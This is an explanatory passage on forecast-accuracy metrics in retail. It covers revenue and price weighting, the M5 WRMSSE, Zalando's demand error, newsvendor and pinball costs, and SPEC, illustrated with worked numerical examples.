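Kunz and colleagues explain that expensive articles usually earn more profit per sale, so errors on them cost more. Zalando feeds its forecasts into a program that sets discounts, and the team simulated how different accuracy measures, including weighted versions of MAE, would affect that program. Measures close to RMSE led to the best results because outliers mattered a great deal, so the team chose squared errors. They note the drawback that a small part of the data largely determines the score, which reflects little of the accuracy on the many articles with low and sparse demand.

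Zalando also reports a "demand bias", which is the error in total sales value at list prices, as a share of the total:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,t} b_i\,(\hat{y}_{it} - y_{it})}{\sum_{i,t} b_i\, y_{it}} .$$

Here a positive value means the forecasts were too high. In a test on ten weeks of German clothing sales, a LightGBM model had a demand error of 0.489, fairly close to the 0.449 of Zalando's own neural network. But the LightGBM forecasts were on average 30% too high in total value, while the neural network's were 5% too low. The naive forecast was only 8% too high on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between weeks, so its weekly errors partly cancelled out in the average.

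The bias uses list prices, so an article sold at half price counts as if the customer had paid in full. The bias therefore does not measure the revenue that Zalando missed.

### Weights taken from the outcome

A fixed price is harmless because it does not depend on how many units sell. If the weight depends on actual sales, the best forecast changes. Suppose a company wants busy days to count more and multiplies each day's squared error by that day's revenue. At a constant price, this is the same as weighting by the number of units sold, $Y$. The expected penalty is then proportional to $E[Y(Y-x)^2]$, and setting its slope to zero gives

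$$E[Y(Y-x)] = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \frac{E[Y^2]}{E[Y]} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu} .$$

For a product with Poisson sales and a mean of 0.5 a day, $E[Y^2]$ is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The best forecast is therefore 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 units a day, three times average sales. Over 100 days, the company would forecast 150 units and sell about 50.

Gneiting proves a general version of this result. Weighting a score by some function $w(Y)$ of the outcome has the same effect on the best forecast as multiplying the probability of each outcome by its weight and rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For squared error, the best forecast becomes $E[Y\,w(Y)]/E[w(Y)]$. In the Poisson example, the probabilities change as follows:

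| Units sold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 61% | 30% | 8% | 1% |
| After weighting by units sold | 0% | 61% | 30% | 9% |

Days without sales no longer count, so a forecast that is too high on those days adds nothing to the error. The same table shows that the weighting raises the median from 0 to 1. The forecast with the lowest weighted absolute error therefore moves from zero to twice the average sales.

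The distortion is smaller if the company weights each product's MSE by its sales over the whole test instead of weighting each day separately. If sales on different days are independent, the best forecast for a test of $h$ days is

$$x = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{h\mu} ,$$

which is $\mu + 1/h$ for Poisson sales. For the product with a mean of 0.5, this gives 0.75 in a four-day test and 0.54 in a 28-day test, still 7% too high. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to take the weights from a period before the test. Weights based on the outcome are also harmless in the value-weighted WAPE, because there they only cancel a division by the same sales.

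### When price and quantity move together

Promotions lower the price and raise the quantity sold. Suppose a shop sells 10 units a week at €10 in normal weeks and 40 at €5 in promotion weeks, and half of all weeks have promotions. Revenue is €100 in a normal week and €200 in a promotion week, so the average is €150. Multiplying the mean price of €7.50 by the mean quantity of 25 gives €187.50, which is 25% too high.

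The difference is the covariance between price $P$ and quantity $Q$:

$$E[PQ] = E[P]\,E[Q] + \operatorname{Cov}(P,Q) = 187.50 - 37.50 = 150 .$$

The covariance between quantity and price is negative because high quantities come with low prices. A company can therefore forecast average sales and average price perfectly and still overestimate its revenue by multiplying them.

Forecasting the quantity at each planned price, then multiplying each quantity by its price before averaging, can avoid the error. Zalando's system is suited to this because it predicts demand for each article at 15 discount levels from 0% to 70%. A cruder correction is to divide past revenue by past units and use the result as the price. In the example, this gives €300/50 = €6 per unit, and €6 × 25 units is the correct €150. This works only if promotions stay as frequent and as deep as before.

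The link between price and quantity also affects the scoring of unit forecasts. If the forecaster knows the promotion calendar, each week's price is a fixed weight, and the best forecasts are 10 and 40 units. If the forecaster does not know which weeks will have a promotion, the price behaves like a weight taken from the outcome:

| Squared-error score | Best single forecast |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | 25 units |
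| Price × squared error | $E[PQ]/E[P]$ = 150/7.5 = 20 units |
| (Price × error)² | $E[P^2Q]/E[P^2]$ = 1,000/62.5 = 16 units |

Normal weeks have higher prices and lower sales than promotion weeks, so weighting errors by price favors a forecast below the mean. An evaluator who wants to keep the mean as the target can use one constant price per product, such as the list price, but this overvalues errors in promotion weeks.

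Kolassa notes that promotions change the variance of demand as well as its average, and that Walmart uses promotions much less than most retailers do. This problem therefore probably matters more at other retailers than in the Walmart data from the M5 competition.

### The M5 scoring rule

The M5 competition made revenue weights well known among forecasters. Its score, the weighted root mean squared scaled error (WRMSSE), has three parts. The organisers computed an RMSSE for each of the 42,840 series over the 28 test days. They gave each series a weight based on its dollar sales, meaning units sold times price, in the last 28 days of the training data. And they treated the twelve levels of aggregation, from total sales down to single products in single stores, as equally important. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*,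 write the rule as

$$\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840} w_i \times \text{RMSSE}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{12} \times \frac{R_i}{R_{\text{total}}} ,$$

where $R_i$ is the dollar sales of series $i$ and $R_{\text{total}}$ is the dollar sales of all products together. The weights on each level add up to one twelfth, because every level divides the same total revenue in a different way.

| Level | Number of series | Share of the score's weight |
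|---|---|---|
| Totals for states, stores, categories and departments, and the grand total (nine levels) | 154 | 75% |
| Products, all stores together | 3,049 | 8.3% |
| Products by state | 9,147 | 8.3% |
| Products by store | 30,490 | 8.3% |

The series for total sales therefore has as much weight as all 30,490 product–store series combined. Ma and Fildes point out that a method can forecast individual products very well and still get a poor overall score.

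Makridakis and colleagues chose squared errors because they wanted forecasts of average sales, not forecasts close to zero. They chose dollar weights to find methods useful to retailers, expecting such methods to be most accurate on the series that bring in the most revenue. The competition was not about any particular business decision, so they saw no obvious reason to favour one level and weighted all levels equally.

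The scaling and the weights are separate choices. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) follows the M5 procedure but leaves out the revenue weights, because a carmaker plans production by number of vehicles.

Taking the weights from the training data avoids the distortion of weighting by the outcome and lets participants know the weights before they submit. But a product with no sales in a store during those 28 days has zero weight there, so a bad forecast for it affects the score only through the higher levels.

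Despite the dollar weights, the WRMSSE is a revenue-weighted average of scaled errors, not an error in dollars. Take two products that each brought in 1,000 dollars in the last 28 training days:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 dollar | 100 dollars |
| Units sold in 28 days | 1,000 | 10 |
| Past RMSE of the naive forecast | 10 units | 0.7 units |
| RMSE of the new forecast | 8 units | 0.56 units |
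| RMSSE | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| RMSE in dollars | 8 | 56 |

Both products add the same amount to the WRMSSE, although the error on product B is seven times as large in dollars. The reason is that a product's contribution is proportional to

$$R_i \times \text{RMSSE}_i = \frac{R_i}{S_i} \times \text{RMSE}_i ,$$

where $S_i$ is the past RMSE of the naive forecast. One unit of RMSE therefore has a weight of $R_i/S_i$ instead of the price. This is 100 for product A and about 1,430 for product B, a ratio of 14, while the prices have a ratio of 100. The score gives more weight to errors on products whose past sales were steady relative to their volume.

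The higher levels also do not measure the error in total sales value. Their series are sums of units, and dollars are used only in the weights. If a method forecasts one unit too many of product A and one too few of product B, the errors cancel in the unit total, although forecast revenue is 99 dollars too low.

Hewamalage and colleagues compare the WRMSSE with PRICE_MAE, an alternative they describe as an error in dollars. However, their formula multiplies each product's MAE in units by its share of revenue, so the result is in units. It also counts sales volume twice, once in the revenue share and once in the larger unit errors of fast sellers. For example, if products A and B bring in equal revenue at prices of 1 and 100 dollars, and their MAEs are 6 and 0.4 units, A contributes 15 times as much as B to PRICE_MAE. Yet A's error is only 6 dollars, while B's is 40 dollars. Multiplying each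 MAE by the product's price alone would give an error in dollars.

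## When money weighting changes the winner, and whether it should

If one method is better than another on every product, it wins whatever the prices are. Money weights can reverse a ranking only when each method is better on some products and the method with the larger error in units does better on the expensive ones. If the score is weighted by revenue, that method has to do better on the products with high revenue.

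Suppose a shop tests two methods for two days on two items, one priced at €1 and the other at €10. The lower score in each row is in bold.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on the cheap item, in units | 0 and 100 | 60 and 60 |
| Misses on the dear item, in units | 10 and 10 | 0 and 17 |
| MAE in units | **30** | 34.25 |
| RMSE in units | 50.5 | **43.3** |
| MAE in money | €75 | **€72.50** |
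| RMSE in money | **€86.60** | €95.00 |

Changing either the average or the unit reverses the ranking, and changing both restores it.

A's absolute error is 20 units lower on the cheap item, and B's is 3 units lower on the expensive one. At these prices, A's advantage is worth €20 and B's is worth €30. B has the lower money-weighted error as long as the expensive item costs more than 20/3 ≈ 6.7 times as much as the cheap one.

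Squared errors reverse the advantages. A's single miss of 100 makes its squared errors on the cheap item 2,800 higher than B's, while on the expensive item they are 89 lower. The money RMSE squares the price too, so the 89 counts as 8,900 and A wins. The ranking changes when the expensive item's price is 5.6 times the cheap item's. If the shop multiplied the squared errors by the price only once, as Zalando does, the 89 would count as 890 and B would still win.

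For any number of products, let $d_i$ be A's error on product $i$ minus B's, and let $w_i$ be the weight. With bars for averages over the products,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i d_i = \bar{w}\,\bar{d} + \operatorname{Cov}(w, d) .$$

The first term on the right always favours the method that wins without weights. The ranking changes only if the covariance has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude. For the absolute errors above, the differences are −20 and 3, so the first term is 5.5 × (−8.5) = −46.75. The covariance is 51.75, so the sum is +5, in favour of B.

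Large price differences alone are therefore not enough to change a ranking. If A's advantage is unrelated to price, the covariance is close to zero and A stays ahead. Two methods that are almost equally good can change places more easily, because $\bar{d}$ is then small and a chance covariance can outweigh it.

### Total sales value

Scoring forecasts on total revenue can reverse their ranking even when all prices are the same. Suppose a shop stocks 10,000 products at €10 each, and daily sales of each product follow an independent Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5. Total daily sales then average 5,000 units, or €50,000, with a standard deviation of √5,000 ≈ 71 units, or about €700.

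| Forecast | MAE per product | RMSE per product | Typical error in total sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every product | €5.00 | €8.66 | €50,000 |
| 0.5 for every product | €6.07 | €7.07 | €700 |
| 1 for a random half of the products, 0 for the rest | €6.07 | €8.66 | €700 |

The zero forecast has the lowest MAE but misses the whole day's revenue. Its errors are never negative, so none cancel in the total. The second forecast's absolute errors add up to more, about €60,700, but its positive and negative errors mostly cancel. Even if the weather typically moved all sales up or down together by 5%, the second forecast would miss the day's revenue by about €2,600, a twentieth of the zero forecast's error.

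The forecast in the last row is useless for deciding which products to order, yet its total is as accurate as the second forecast's. NTT DATA's *Measuring forecast accuracy* (2022), a consultancy's guide, recommends measuring errors by product and location because companies control their costs at that level.

The same reversal occurs in real data. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, used monthly dollar sales from a marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site work, covering the 1,887 business customers with enough history to test. The company's own method, which takes last year's figure for the same month and adjusts it for recent growth, came second of 19 methods on total sales but 23rd of 25 on individual customers. When both rankings used the same 19 methods and the same test periods, it came second on total sales and 17th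 on individual customers.

In a typical month the total moved by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's figure moved by 32%. Using last year's figure as the forecast works for a smooth seasonal total, but for a single customer it also repeats whatever happened by chance that year.

Islam and Mohammed then checked whether the reversal came from the greater weight of large customers in a total or from the adding up itself. When they weighted each customer's score by its average monthly sales, the company's method rose only from 23rd to 20th. It evidently did badly on large customers as well as small ones, so the weighting had little effect on its rank.

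The advantage on the total also disappeared quickly when they split the customers into groups. With five groups sorted by customer size, each with more than 1,100 customers, the method fell from second to 14th of 19. With five random groups, it fell only to sixth, because each group included some large customers and had smoother sales.

### The same forecasts with and without revenue weights

Few studies score the same forecasts with and without money weighting. Hewamalage and colleagues, in their study of the M5 rule, compared how different measures ranked the top 50 entries. The table shows the rank correlation between two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

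| Change in the measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| RMSSE, adding revenue weights | 0.73 |
| MASE, adding revenue weights | 0.76 |
| Symmetric percentage error, adding revenue weights | 0.68 |
| MASE to RMSSE, without revenue weights | 0.94 |
| MASE to RMSSE, with revenue weights | 0.93 |

Among 50 methods, a correlation of 0.73 between two rankings means a method typically moves about 11 places, and 0.94 means about 5. In this comparison, adding revenue weights changed the ranking more than switching between absolute and squared errors did.

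The test probably exaggerates the effect for methods in general. The 50 entries were the best by the revenue-weighted score, and most had similar scores. According to Makridakis and colleagues, all of them beat the best benchmark by more than 14%, but only five beat it by more than 20%. Small changes in score could therefore move an entry many places. A rank correlation also does not show whether the winner changed.

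The correlation for plain MAE is only 0.26, but prices are probably not the main reason. The weighted version, PRICE_MAE, counts sales volume twice, so the total sales series influences it far more than it influences plain MAE.

At Zalando the first two places stayed the same. Kunz and colleagues report the price-weighted "demand error" and the ordinary RMSE for four methods, averaged over ten weeks:

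| Method | Price-weighted demand error | RMSE in units |
|---|---|---|
| Zalando's neural network | 0.449 | 9.59 |
| LightGBM | 0.489 | 9.74 |
| DeepAR, another neural network | 0.593 | 12.44 |
| Naive forecast | 0.603 | 11.75 |

DeepAR and the naive forecast swap places between the two measures, but the gap between them is small under both compared with the variation between weeks. The gap between the top two changes more. LightGBM's error is 9% higher than the Zalando network's with price weights but only 2% higher without them. The network may be especially good on expensive articles, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the demand error also divides by each week's demand. Weeks with high sales therefore count for less in its average than in the average RMSE.

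Revenue weights reordered the M5 entries considerably but changed the rankings little in the other two tests. Their effect depends on the methods and products, and a company can measure it by scoring its own forecasts with and without the weights.

### The argument for revenue weights

The case for revenue weights depends on three claims: that some products are more important to a company than others, that revenue shows how important each one is, and that an accuracy measure should give important products more weight.

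Few people would dispute that products differ in importance. In a chapter on product portfolios, Manning notes that many companies measure accuracy by category rather than with a single score for all products, on the assumption that products within a category are similar enough to compare. Manning proposes value weights so that one score can cover a mixed range.

Every average over products uses some set of weights, even if nobody chose them, so a company does better to choose them deliberately.

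The claim that revenue shows importance is more open to dispute. Makridakis and colleagues make it almost by definition, because they describe series of high importance as those with significant sales in money. Revenue is practical to use because every company already knows it for each product, whereas a company would have to estimate the losses from forecast errors separately.

The argument that more important products should get more accurate forecasts is strongest when a company has to use one method for all its products, because the weights then determine which products get the better forecasts. A company that can choose a method for each product separately can do so without weights. In the example with two items, using A for the cheap item and B for the expensive one gives a total absolute error of 117 units or €270. Using A for both gives 120 units or €300, and using B for both gives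 137 units or €290.

Choosing separately takes a lot of data, however, and the gain can be small. For each customer, the marketplace that Islam and Mohammed studied averages the forecasts of the three methods that did best on that customer's past sales. This closed 55% of the gap between always using the company's old method and picking the best method with hindsight. Using DeepAR for every customer with enough history, and the old method for the rest, closed 52%. A company can therefore reasonably settle for one good method, and it then has to decide which products matter most.

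### Revenue and profit

A product can bring in a lot of revenue but little profit. Suppose an electronics shop earns €25 on a €500 television and €12 on a €20 cable. Method A misses by 10 televisions and 100 cables, and method B misses by 14 televisions and 50 cables.

| Total absolute error | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| In units | 110 | **64** |
| Weighted by price | **€7,000** | €8,000 |
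| Weighted by gross profit | €1,450 | **€950** |

Weighting errors by price puts A first because televisions account for most of the revenue. B comes first under profit weights because the shop earns nearly half as much on a cable as on a television.

The obvious answer to this objection is to weight errors by profit instead of price. NTT DATA calls measuring forecast error by gross profit a best practice but gives no evidence for it. If every product has the same percentage margin, switching to profit doesn't change which forecast wins, because every weight shrinks by the same proportion. The objection therefore matters most for companies whose margins vary widely across products.

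Weighting errors by profit also causes problems. Supermarkets sometimes sell a product below cost to attract customers. Its gross profit is negative, so a larger error would improve the score unless the company sets a minimum weight. Profit also reflects the loss from a missed sale better than the loss from surplus stock. If a television with a gross profit of €25 goes unsold, it ties up the €475 that the shop paid for it.

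### Factories and shelves

Some decisions depend on the number of units, whatever they cost. *Automobile demand forecasting* covers 4,386 series of monthly orders for a German premium carmaker, split by market and product type. The study leaves out revenue weights because production must be planned by volume and because the weights "can distort results". It also warns that at this level even an error of one car can be a large share of demand and lead to costly reserves of parts and capacity.

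The objection is sound for this kind of planning. A car that sells for three times as much still needs only one steering wheel. The objection also holds for supermarket shelf space, since a case of water takes up more room than a bottle of perfume that costs fifty times as much.

But a score without revenue weights does not necessarily measure volume. *Automobile demand forecasting* averages each series' RMSSE with equal weights at every level. A car type that sells 2 units a month in some market counts as much as one that sells 2,000, so the score does not show how many cars the forecasts missed by. A WAPE in units would fit the stated purpose better. The study also does not report revenue-weighted scores, so readers cannot tell from it how much they would have distorted the comparison.

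A defender of weights can accept the objection and choose the weight to suit the decision. For the same unit forecasts, a production planner can measure the error in cars, a warehouse manager in cubic metres and a finance department in euros. The objection therefore counts against using revenue for every purpose, but not against weighting by importance.

### Cheap essentials and slow sellers

A cheap product can be essential to a much larger sale. Chin and colleagues studied a company that supplies spare parts under a contract. The company is judged on complete orders, and an order fails if even one requested part is missing.

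Suppose an order needs four parts that cost €1,000 each and one that costs €1. If each part is in stock 95% of the time, independently of the others, the company can fill 0.95⁵ = 77% of such orders. Suppose a new forecasting method raises availability to 99% for the expensive parts but lowers it to 50% for the cheap one. The company can then fill only 0.99⁴ × 0.5 = 48% of these orders. A price-weighted error would hardly reflect this problem, because the cheap part has only 0.025% of the weight.

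A company with order records could weight each part by the value of the orders that include it, which would give all five parts the same weight. Without such records, planners can list the essential products and score them separately, or set a minimum weight. Under these remedies, accuracy still matters more for more important products, but a product's own revenue is no longer the measure of its importance.

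Slow sellers are a different case because together they can have a large weight even when each has very little. Suppose a company has 1,000 products, of which 10 bring in half the revenue in equal parts and 990 share the other half equally. Each slow seller has a weight of only about 0.05%, but a method that forecasts all of them badly does badly on half of the total weight. If it fails on only a few dozen, its money-weighted error will hardly change.

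Squaring the errors can reduce the influence of slow sellers much further. This is probably the main reason Zalando's demand error barely reflects articles with sparse demand. A company that cares about its slow sellers should score them as a separate group.

### A few products deciding the result

Unequal weights make a comparison depend on fewer products and therefore more on luck. Suppose the difference between two methods' scores is independent from product to product and equally noisy for all of them, with variance $\sigma^2$. If the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the variance of the weighted average is $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2$. With $N$ equal weights it would be $\sigma^2/N$. The weighted comparison is therefore as noisy as an unweighted one with

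$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i} w_i^2} = \frac{N}{1+\text{CV}_R^2}$$

products, where $\text{CV}_R$ is the standard deviation of revenue across products divided by its mean. This is the effective number of products. For the nails, hammers and anvils, with revenue shares of 5%, 62% and 33%, it is about 2. For 1,000 products it depends on how concentrated the revenue is:

| Distribution of revenue over 1,000 products | Effective number | Standard error compared with equal weights |
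|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | 1.0 times |
| 200 products bring in 80% | 308 | 1.8 times |
| 10 products bring in 50% | 40 | 5.0 times |

A money RMSE concentrates the weight further because it squares the price. If 90 items are priced at €1 and 10 at €20, with similar errors in units, the effective number of items is 21 when the weights are prices and 10 when they are squared prices. With squared prices, the comparison depends almost entirely on the ten expensive items.

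The M5 score is an extreme case. Even if all the series on each level had the same revenue, the effective number for its 42,840 series would be only 68, mainly because the single series for total sales has a large weight. Unequal revenue lowers the number further. This fits Hewamalage and colleagues' finding that revenue weights made most of the rankings less stable.

The formula can overstate the problem when slow sellers have noisier scores than fast sellers, as they may when a scaled error has a tiny divisor. Giving slow sellers less weight can then make the comparison steadier. The formula can also understate the problem, because a holiday or bad weather affects many products at once.

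Noise is a reason to test for longer, but not by itself a reason to drop the weights. A company that earns half its revenue from ten products needs to know which method forecasts those ten best. Equal weights would reduce the noise, but would count those ten no more than any other products. If a longer test is impossible, the company can compromise by weighting by the square root of revenue. In the last row of the table, this raises the effective number from 40 to about 600. The resulting score can no longer be read simply as an amount of money, so it is better for choosing a method than for reporting losses.

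### Price changes

A price change can alter the money-weighted error even if the forecasts in units are as good as before. If all prices rise by 10%, the average money error rises by 10%. A value-weighted WAPE avoids this because it divides the money error by sales value, which rises by the same percentage.

A change in relative prices can also change the winner. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the shop puts the expensive item on sale for €6 and both methods miss by the same number of units as before. The MAE in money is then €55 for A and €55.50 for B, so A wins instead of B.

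The usual reply is to fix the weights before the test, as the M5 organisers and Zalando do. But weights from a short period, such as the 28 days used in the M5, can be out of season. A shop that sets them in February would give garden furniture almost no weight in a test that runs from April to June. Revenue over a full year, or over the same months of the previous year, is a better basis for seasonal products. New products have no past revenue, so the company has to weight them by planned revenue or score them separately.

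### Reporting both scores

Many of these objections are weaker if a company reports one score in units and one in money. As long as prices are fixed in advance, the two scores differ only in how they combine the products, so the forecaster does not have two targets, as they would if the company reported both MAE and RMSE.

If the same method wins on both scores, the company can choose it without settling how important each product is. If the scores disagree, the evaluator can list each product's weighted difference, $w_i d_i$, from largest to smallest. If two or three products account for the reversal, it may be due to chance, and the company should repeat the comparison on other periods. If one method is better across most of the expensive products and the other across most of the cheap ones, the company can use a different method for each group.

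When a company has to use a single forecasting method, it should weight the errors according to the decision the forecasts will inform. Revenue is a reasonable weight for a sales budget, and for a broad comparison when margins are similar and no cheap product is essential. For production or shelf space, the company should compare methods by their errors in units.

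## From sales value to the cost of a wrong forecast

Weighting errors by price counts each unit of error at the full selling price, whether the forecast was too low or too high. A shop rarely loses that much in either case. Suppose it buys a product for €6, sells it for €10 and can clear leftovers for €4. If it orders one unit too few, it loses the €4 margin on a missed sale. If it orders one unit too many, it loses €2 on the leftover. Sales value is therefore only a proxy for loss, and it doesn't distinguish between forecasts that are too low and those that are too high.

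### The best single order

The newsvendor problem takes its name from a newspaper seller who has to decide in the morning how many papers to buy. It covers any shop that orders once, before it knows demand, and cannot keep leftovers for the next period. Let $Q$ be the order, $Y$ the demand, $c_u$ the loss on each missing unit and $c_o$ the loss on each surplus unit. The cost of error is then

$$C(Q,Y) = c_u \max(Y-Q,\,0) + c_o \max(Q-Y,\,0) .$$

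Raising the order from $Q$ by one unit saves $c_u$ if demand is above $Q$ and costs $c_o$ if it is not. With $F(Q)$ for the probability that demand is $Q$ or less, the expected cost changes by

$$c_o F(Q) - c_u\,(1-F(Q)) = (c_u+c_o)\,F(Q) - c_u .$$

This is negative while $F(Q)$ is below $c_u/(c_u+c_o)$, so the best order is the first quantity at which

$$F(Q) \ge \frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o} = \frac{4}{4+2} \approx 0.67 .$$

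The shop should order the 67th percentile of demand. For the product with the occasional large order, which sells 1, 2, 3 or 12 units with probabilities of 20%, 40%, 20% and 20%, that is 3 units:

| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | €12.00 | €9.20 | €8.80 | €9.60 | €16.00 |

The best forecast by MAE is the median, 2, and the best by RMSE is the mean, 4. A shop that orders either amount pays more than it has to.

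The right percentile depends on what happens to leftovers. If they are worthless, as with fresh fish, a surplus unit costs €6 and the best order falls to the 40th percentile, below the median. If they can be sold later, a surplus unit costs only its storage until the next delivery. At one cent a day, the best order rises to the 99.75th percentile. The shop should then keep one unit on the shelf even for a product that sells one unit every 20 days on average, where a forecast of zero gives the lowest MAE.

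### Pinball loss, with MAE as a special case

Forecasters score a forecast $x$ of the quantile at level $\tau$ with the quantile loss, also called pinball loss:

$$L_\tau(x,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-x) & \text{if } y \ge x, \\ (1-\tau)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y < x. \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 2/3$, a missing unit counts 2/3 and a surplus unit 1/3. Multiplying both by $c_u + c_o = 6$ gives the €4 and €2 of the example. In general,

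$$C(Q,Y) = (c_u+c_o)\,L_\tau(Q,Y), \qquad \tau = \frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o} ,$$

so the newsvendor cost is the pinball loss expressed in money. If the two unit costs are equal, $\tau$ is one half and the pinball loss is half the absolute error. MAE is then the right cost for a single order, as in Blue Yonder's strawberry example.

A small difference in bias can then decide which method is cheaper. Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested seven methods on daily food sales from the Californian stores in the M5 data. They ordered each day's forecast as it stood and charged 1 for a surplus unit and 2, 5 or 10 for a missing one. Two neural networks did best:

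| Cost of a missing unit | 1 (the MAE) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | **1.243** | **1.858** | 3.704 | 6.781 |
| Temporal CNN | 1.293 | 1.888 | **3.674** | **6.652** |

These costs imply that the LSTM was short by an average of 0.615 units a day and over by 0.627, while the temporal CNN was short by 0.595 and over by 0.697. The temporal CNN is cheaper when a missing unit costs more than 3.5 times as much as a surplus one. The gaps are small and come from a single 28-day test, so another month could reverse them. Both networks also cost more than necessary, because at a shortage cost of 10 the shop should order the 91st percentile of demand rather than a forecast of typical sales.

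### When squared error is the right cost

Squared error fits a decision in which each extra unit of error costs more than the last, equally in both directions. Suppose a factory sets its output from the forecast, and correcting the first unit of error costs €1, the second €3 and the third €5. If the forecast is too low, the factory has to move from spare hours to overtime to outside contractors. If it is too high, the factory fills its own warehouse and then rents increasingly expensive space. An error of $e$ units then costs $e^2$ euros, and the best plan is the mean of the possible sales. *The inventory performance of forecasting methods* (Petropoulos, Wang and Disney, 2019) includes quadratic as well as linear costs in its score for a similar reason, which is that swings in stock and orders are themselves expensive.

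RMSE can also matter when every unit costs the same. If forecast errors are unbiased and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the shop adds the right safety stock to each forecast, its expected newsvendor cost is

$$(c_u+c_o)\,\varphi(z)\,\sigma ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $z$ is the normal quantile at level $c_u/(c_u+c_o)$. With the costs above, this is €2.18 for each unit of RMSE, so a method that lowers RMSE by 10% also lowers the cost by 10%. On sparse, skewed series the errors are far from normal and the proportion no longer holds.

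### Lokad's case for errors in dollars

Joannes Vermorel, the founder of Lokad, argues that companies should measure forecast error in dollars instead of percentages, by which he means the cost of the error and not the error times the price. Lokad calls money the only proper unit for judging a forecast and says a company must first work out what its stock costs to hold, how much of it will become obsolete, and what a stock-out costs. Companies that use percentages can skip these questions, which makes percentages convenient in company politics but leaves other departments to turn the forecast into orders.

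Vermorel's main example is a supermarket that acts on the forecast of zero sales. In Lokad's account, the store orders nothing and so has nothing to sell, which makes the forecast perfectly accurate but drives customers away.

A lower error can reduce earnings even without zeros. In Lokad's *What Is a Better Forecast Worth?*, a bookshop decides whether to order a carton of manuals for each of eight course dates. An order earns $36 if the group of students comes and loses $24 if it cancels, so ordering pays on average when the chance of attendance is above 40%. For four dates the group has only inquired, and one of these groups comes. For the other four the group has paid a deposit, and three come.

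| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance given to inquiries | 30% | 45% |
| Chance given to deposits | 50% | 75% |
| Mean squared error of the probabilities | 0.2200 | **0.2075** |
| Orders | deposits only | all eight |
| Earnings | **$84** | $48 |

Forecast 2 is much better for the deposits, but the shop would have ordered for them anyway. For the inquiries, it falls on the wrong side of the 40% threshold.

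Lokad sells software for optimising supply chains, so it profits if companies stop buying on forecast accuracy alone. The newsvendor calculation still supports its argument. It is less clear whether a company can put a figure on every cost.

### Misses in time

Period-by-period errors, including pinball loss, treat a sale forecast one day early as two separate misses. For goods that keep, the real cost is one day's storage. Martin, Spitzer and Kühl (2020), in *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts*, built a measure around this point, the stock-keeping-oriented prediction error costs (SPEC). It treats forecasts as deliveries to an imaginary warehouse and actual demand as withdrawals:

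$$\text{SPEC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{t}(t-i+1)\,\max\{0,\ \alpha_1 U_{it},\ \alpha_2 V_{it}\},$$

$$U_{it} = \min\Big(y_i,\ \sum_{k=1}^{i} y_k - \sum_{j=1}^{t}\hat{y}_j\Big), \qquad V_{it} = \min\Big(\hat{y}_i,\ \sum_{k=1}^{i}\hat{y}_k - \sum_{j=1}^{t} y_j\Big).$$

When positive, $U_{it}$ is the part of period $i$'s demand that is still unmet in period $t$, and $V_{it}$ is the part of period $i$'s delivery that is still in the warehouse. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the cost of shortages and of storage. Martin and colleagues recommend weights that add up to 1 and use 0.75 and 0.25.

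In one example, customers want 8 units in period 9 of a 14-period test. Model A forecasts all 8 units one period early. Model B forecasts only 4, also one period early. Both models are right in the other 12 periods.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.14 | **0.86** |
| RMSE | 3.02 | **2.39** |
| SPEC | **0.14** | 2.00 |

B has the lower MAE and RMSE because it put fewer units in the wrong period. But B never makes up the missing four units, so from period 9 onwards some customers are always waiting. The older measure "periods in stock" also uses running totals, but it lets shortages and surpluses cancel, which SPEC does not.

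Martin and colleagues scored the naive forecast of demand for a carmaker's spare parts and compared the scores with costs calculated from the company's experience. The correlation with these costs was 0.964 for SPEC and −0.021 for MAE. For hourly demand for one product group in five supermarkets, the correlations were 0.912 for SPEC and 0.201 for MAE. SPEC's advantage is partly built in, because the costs used for comparison, like SPEC itself, consisted of storage and missed sales. The naive forecast also favours SPEC, because it gets the size of every sale right but places it one period late.

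The factor $(t-i+1)$ also makes SPEC differ from ordinary storage costs. A unit that waits three periods counts 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 times, whereas storing it for three periods normally costs three times as much as storing it for one. A company that pays a fixed rate per unit and day would have to drop this factor.

### Accuracy and cost in retail

*Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) uses the M5 data to simulate the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. It feeds quantile forecasts from popular methods into an order-up-to policy, which raises stock to a target level at each review. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost about as much as losing sales or more. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best choice, especially for products that sell intermittently and when reviews and deliveries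 were frequent.

The newsvendor rule suggests why. When lost sales are expensive, the order depends on a high percentile of demand, and a method that predicts typical days very well may not predict unusually busy ones well.

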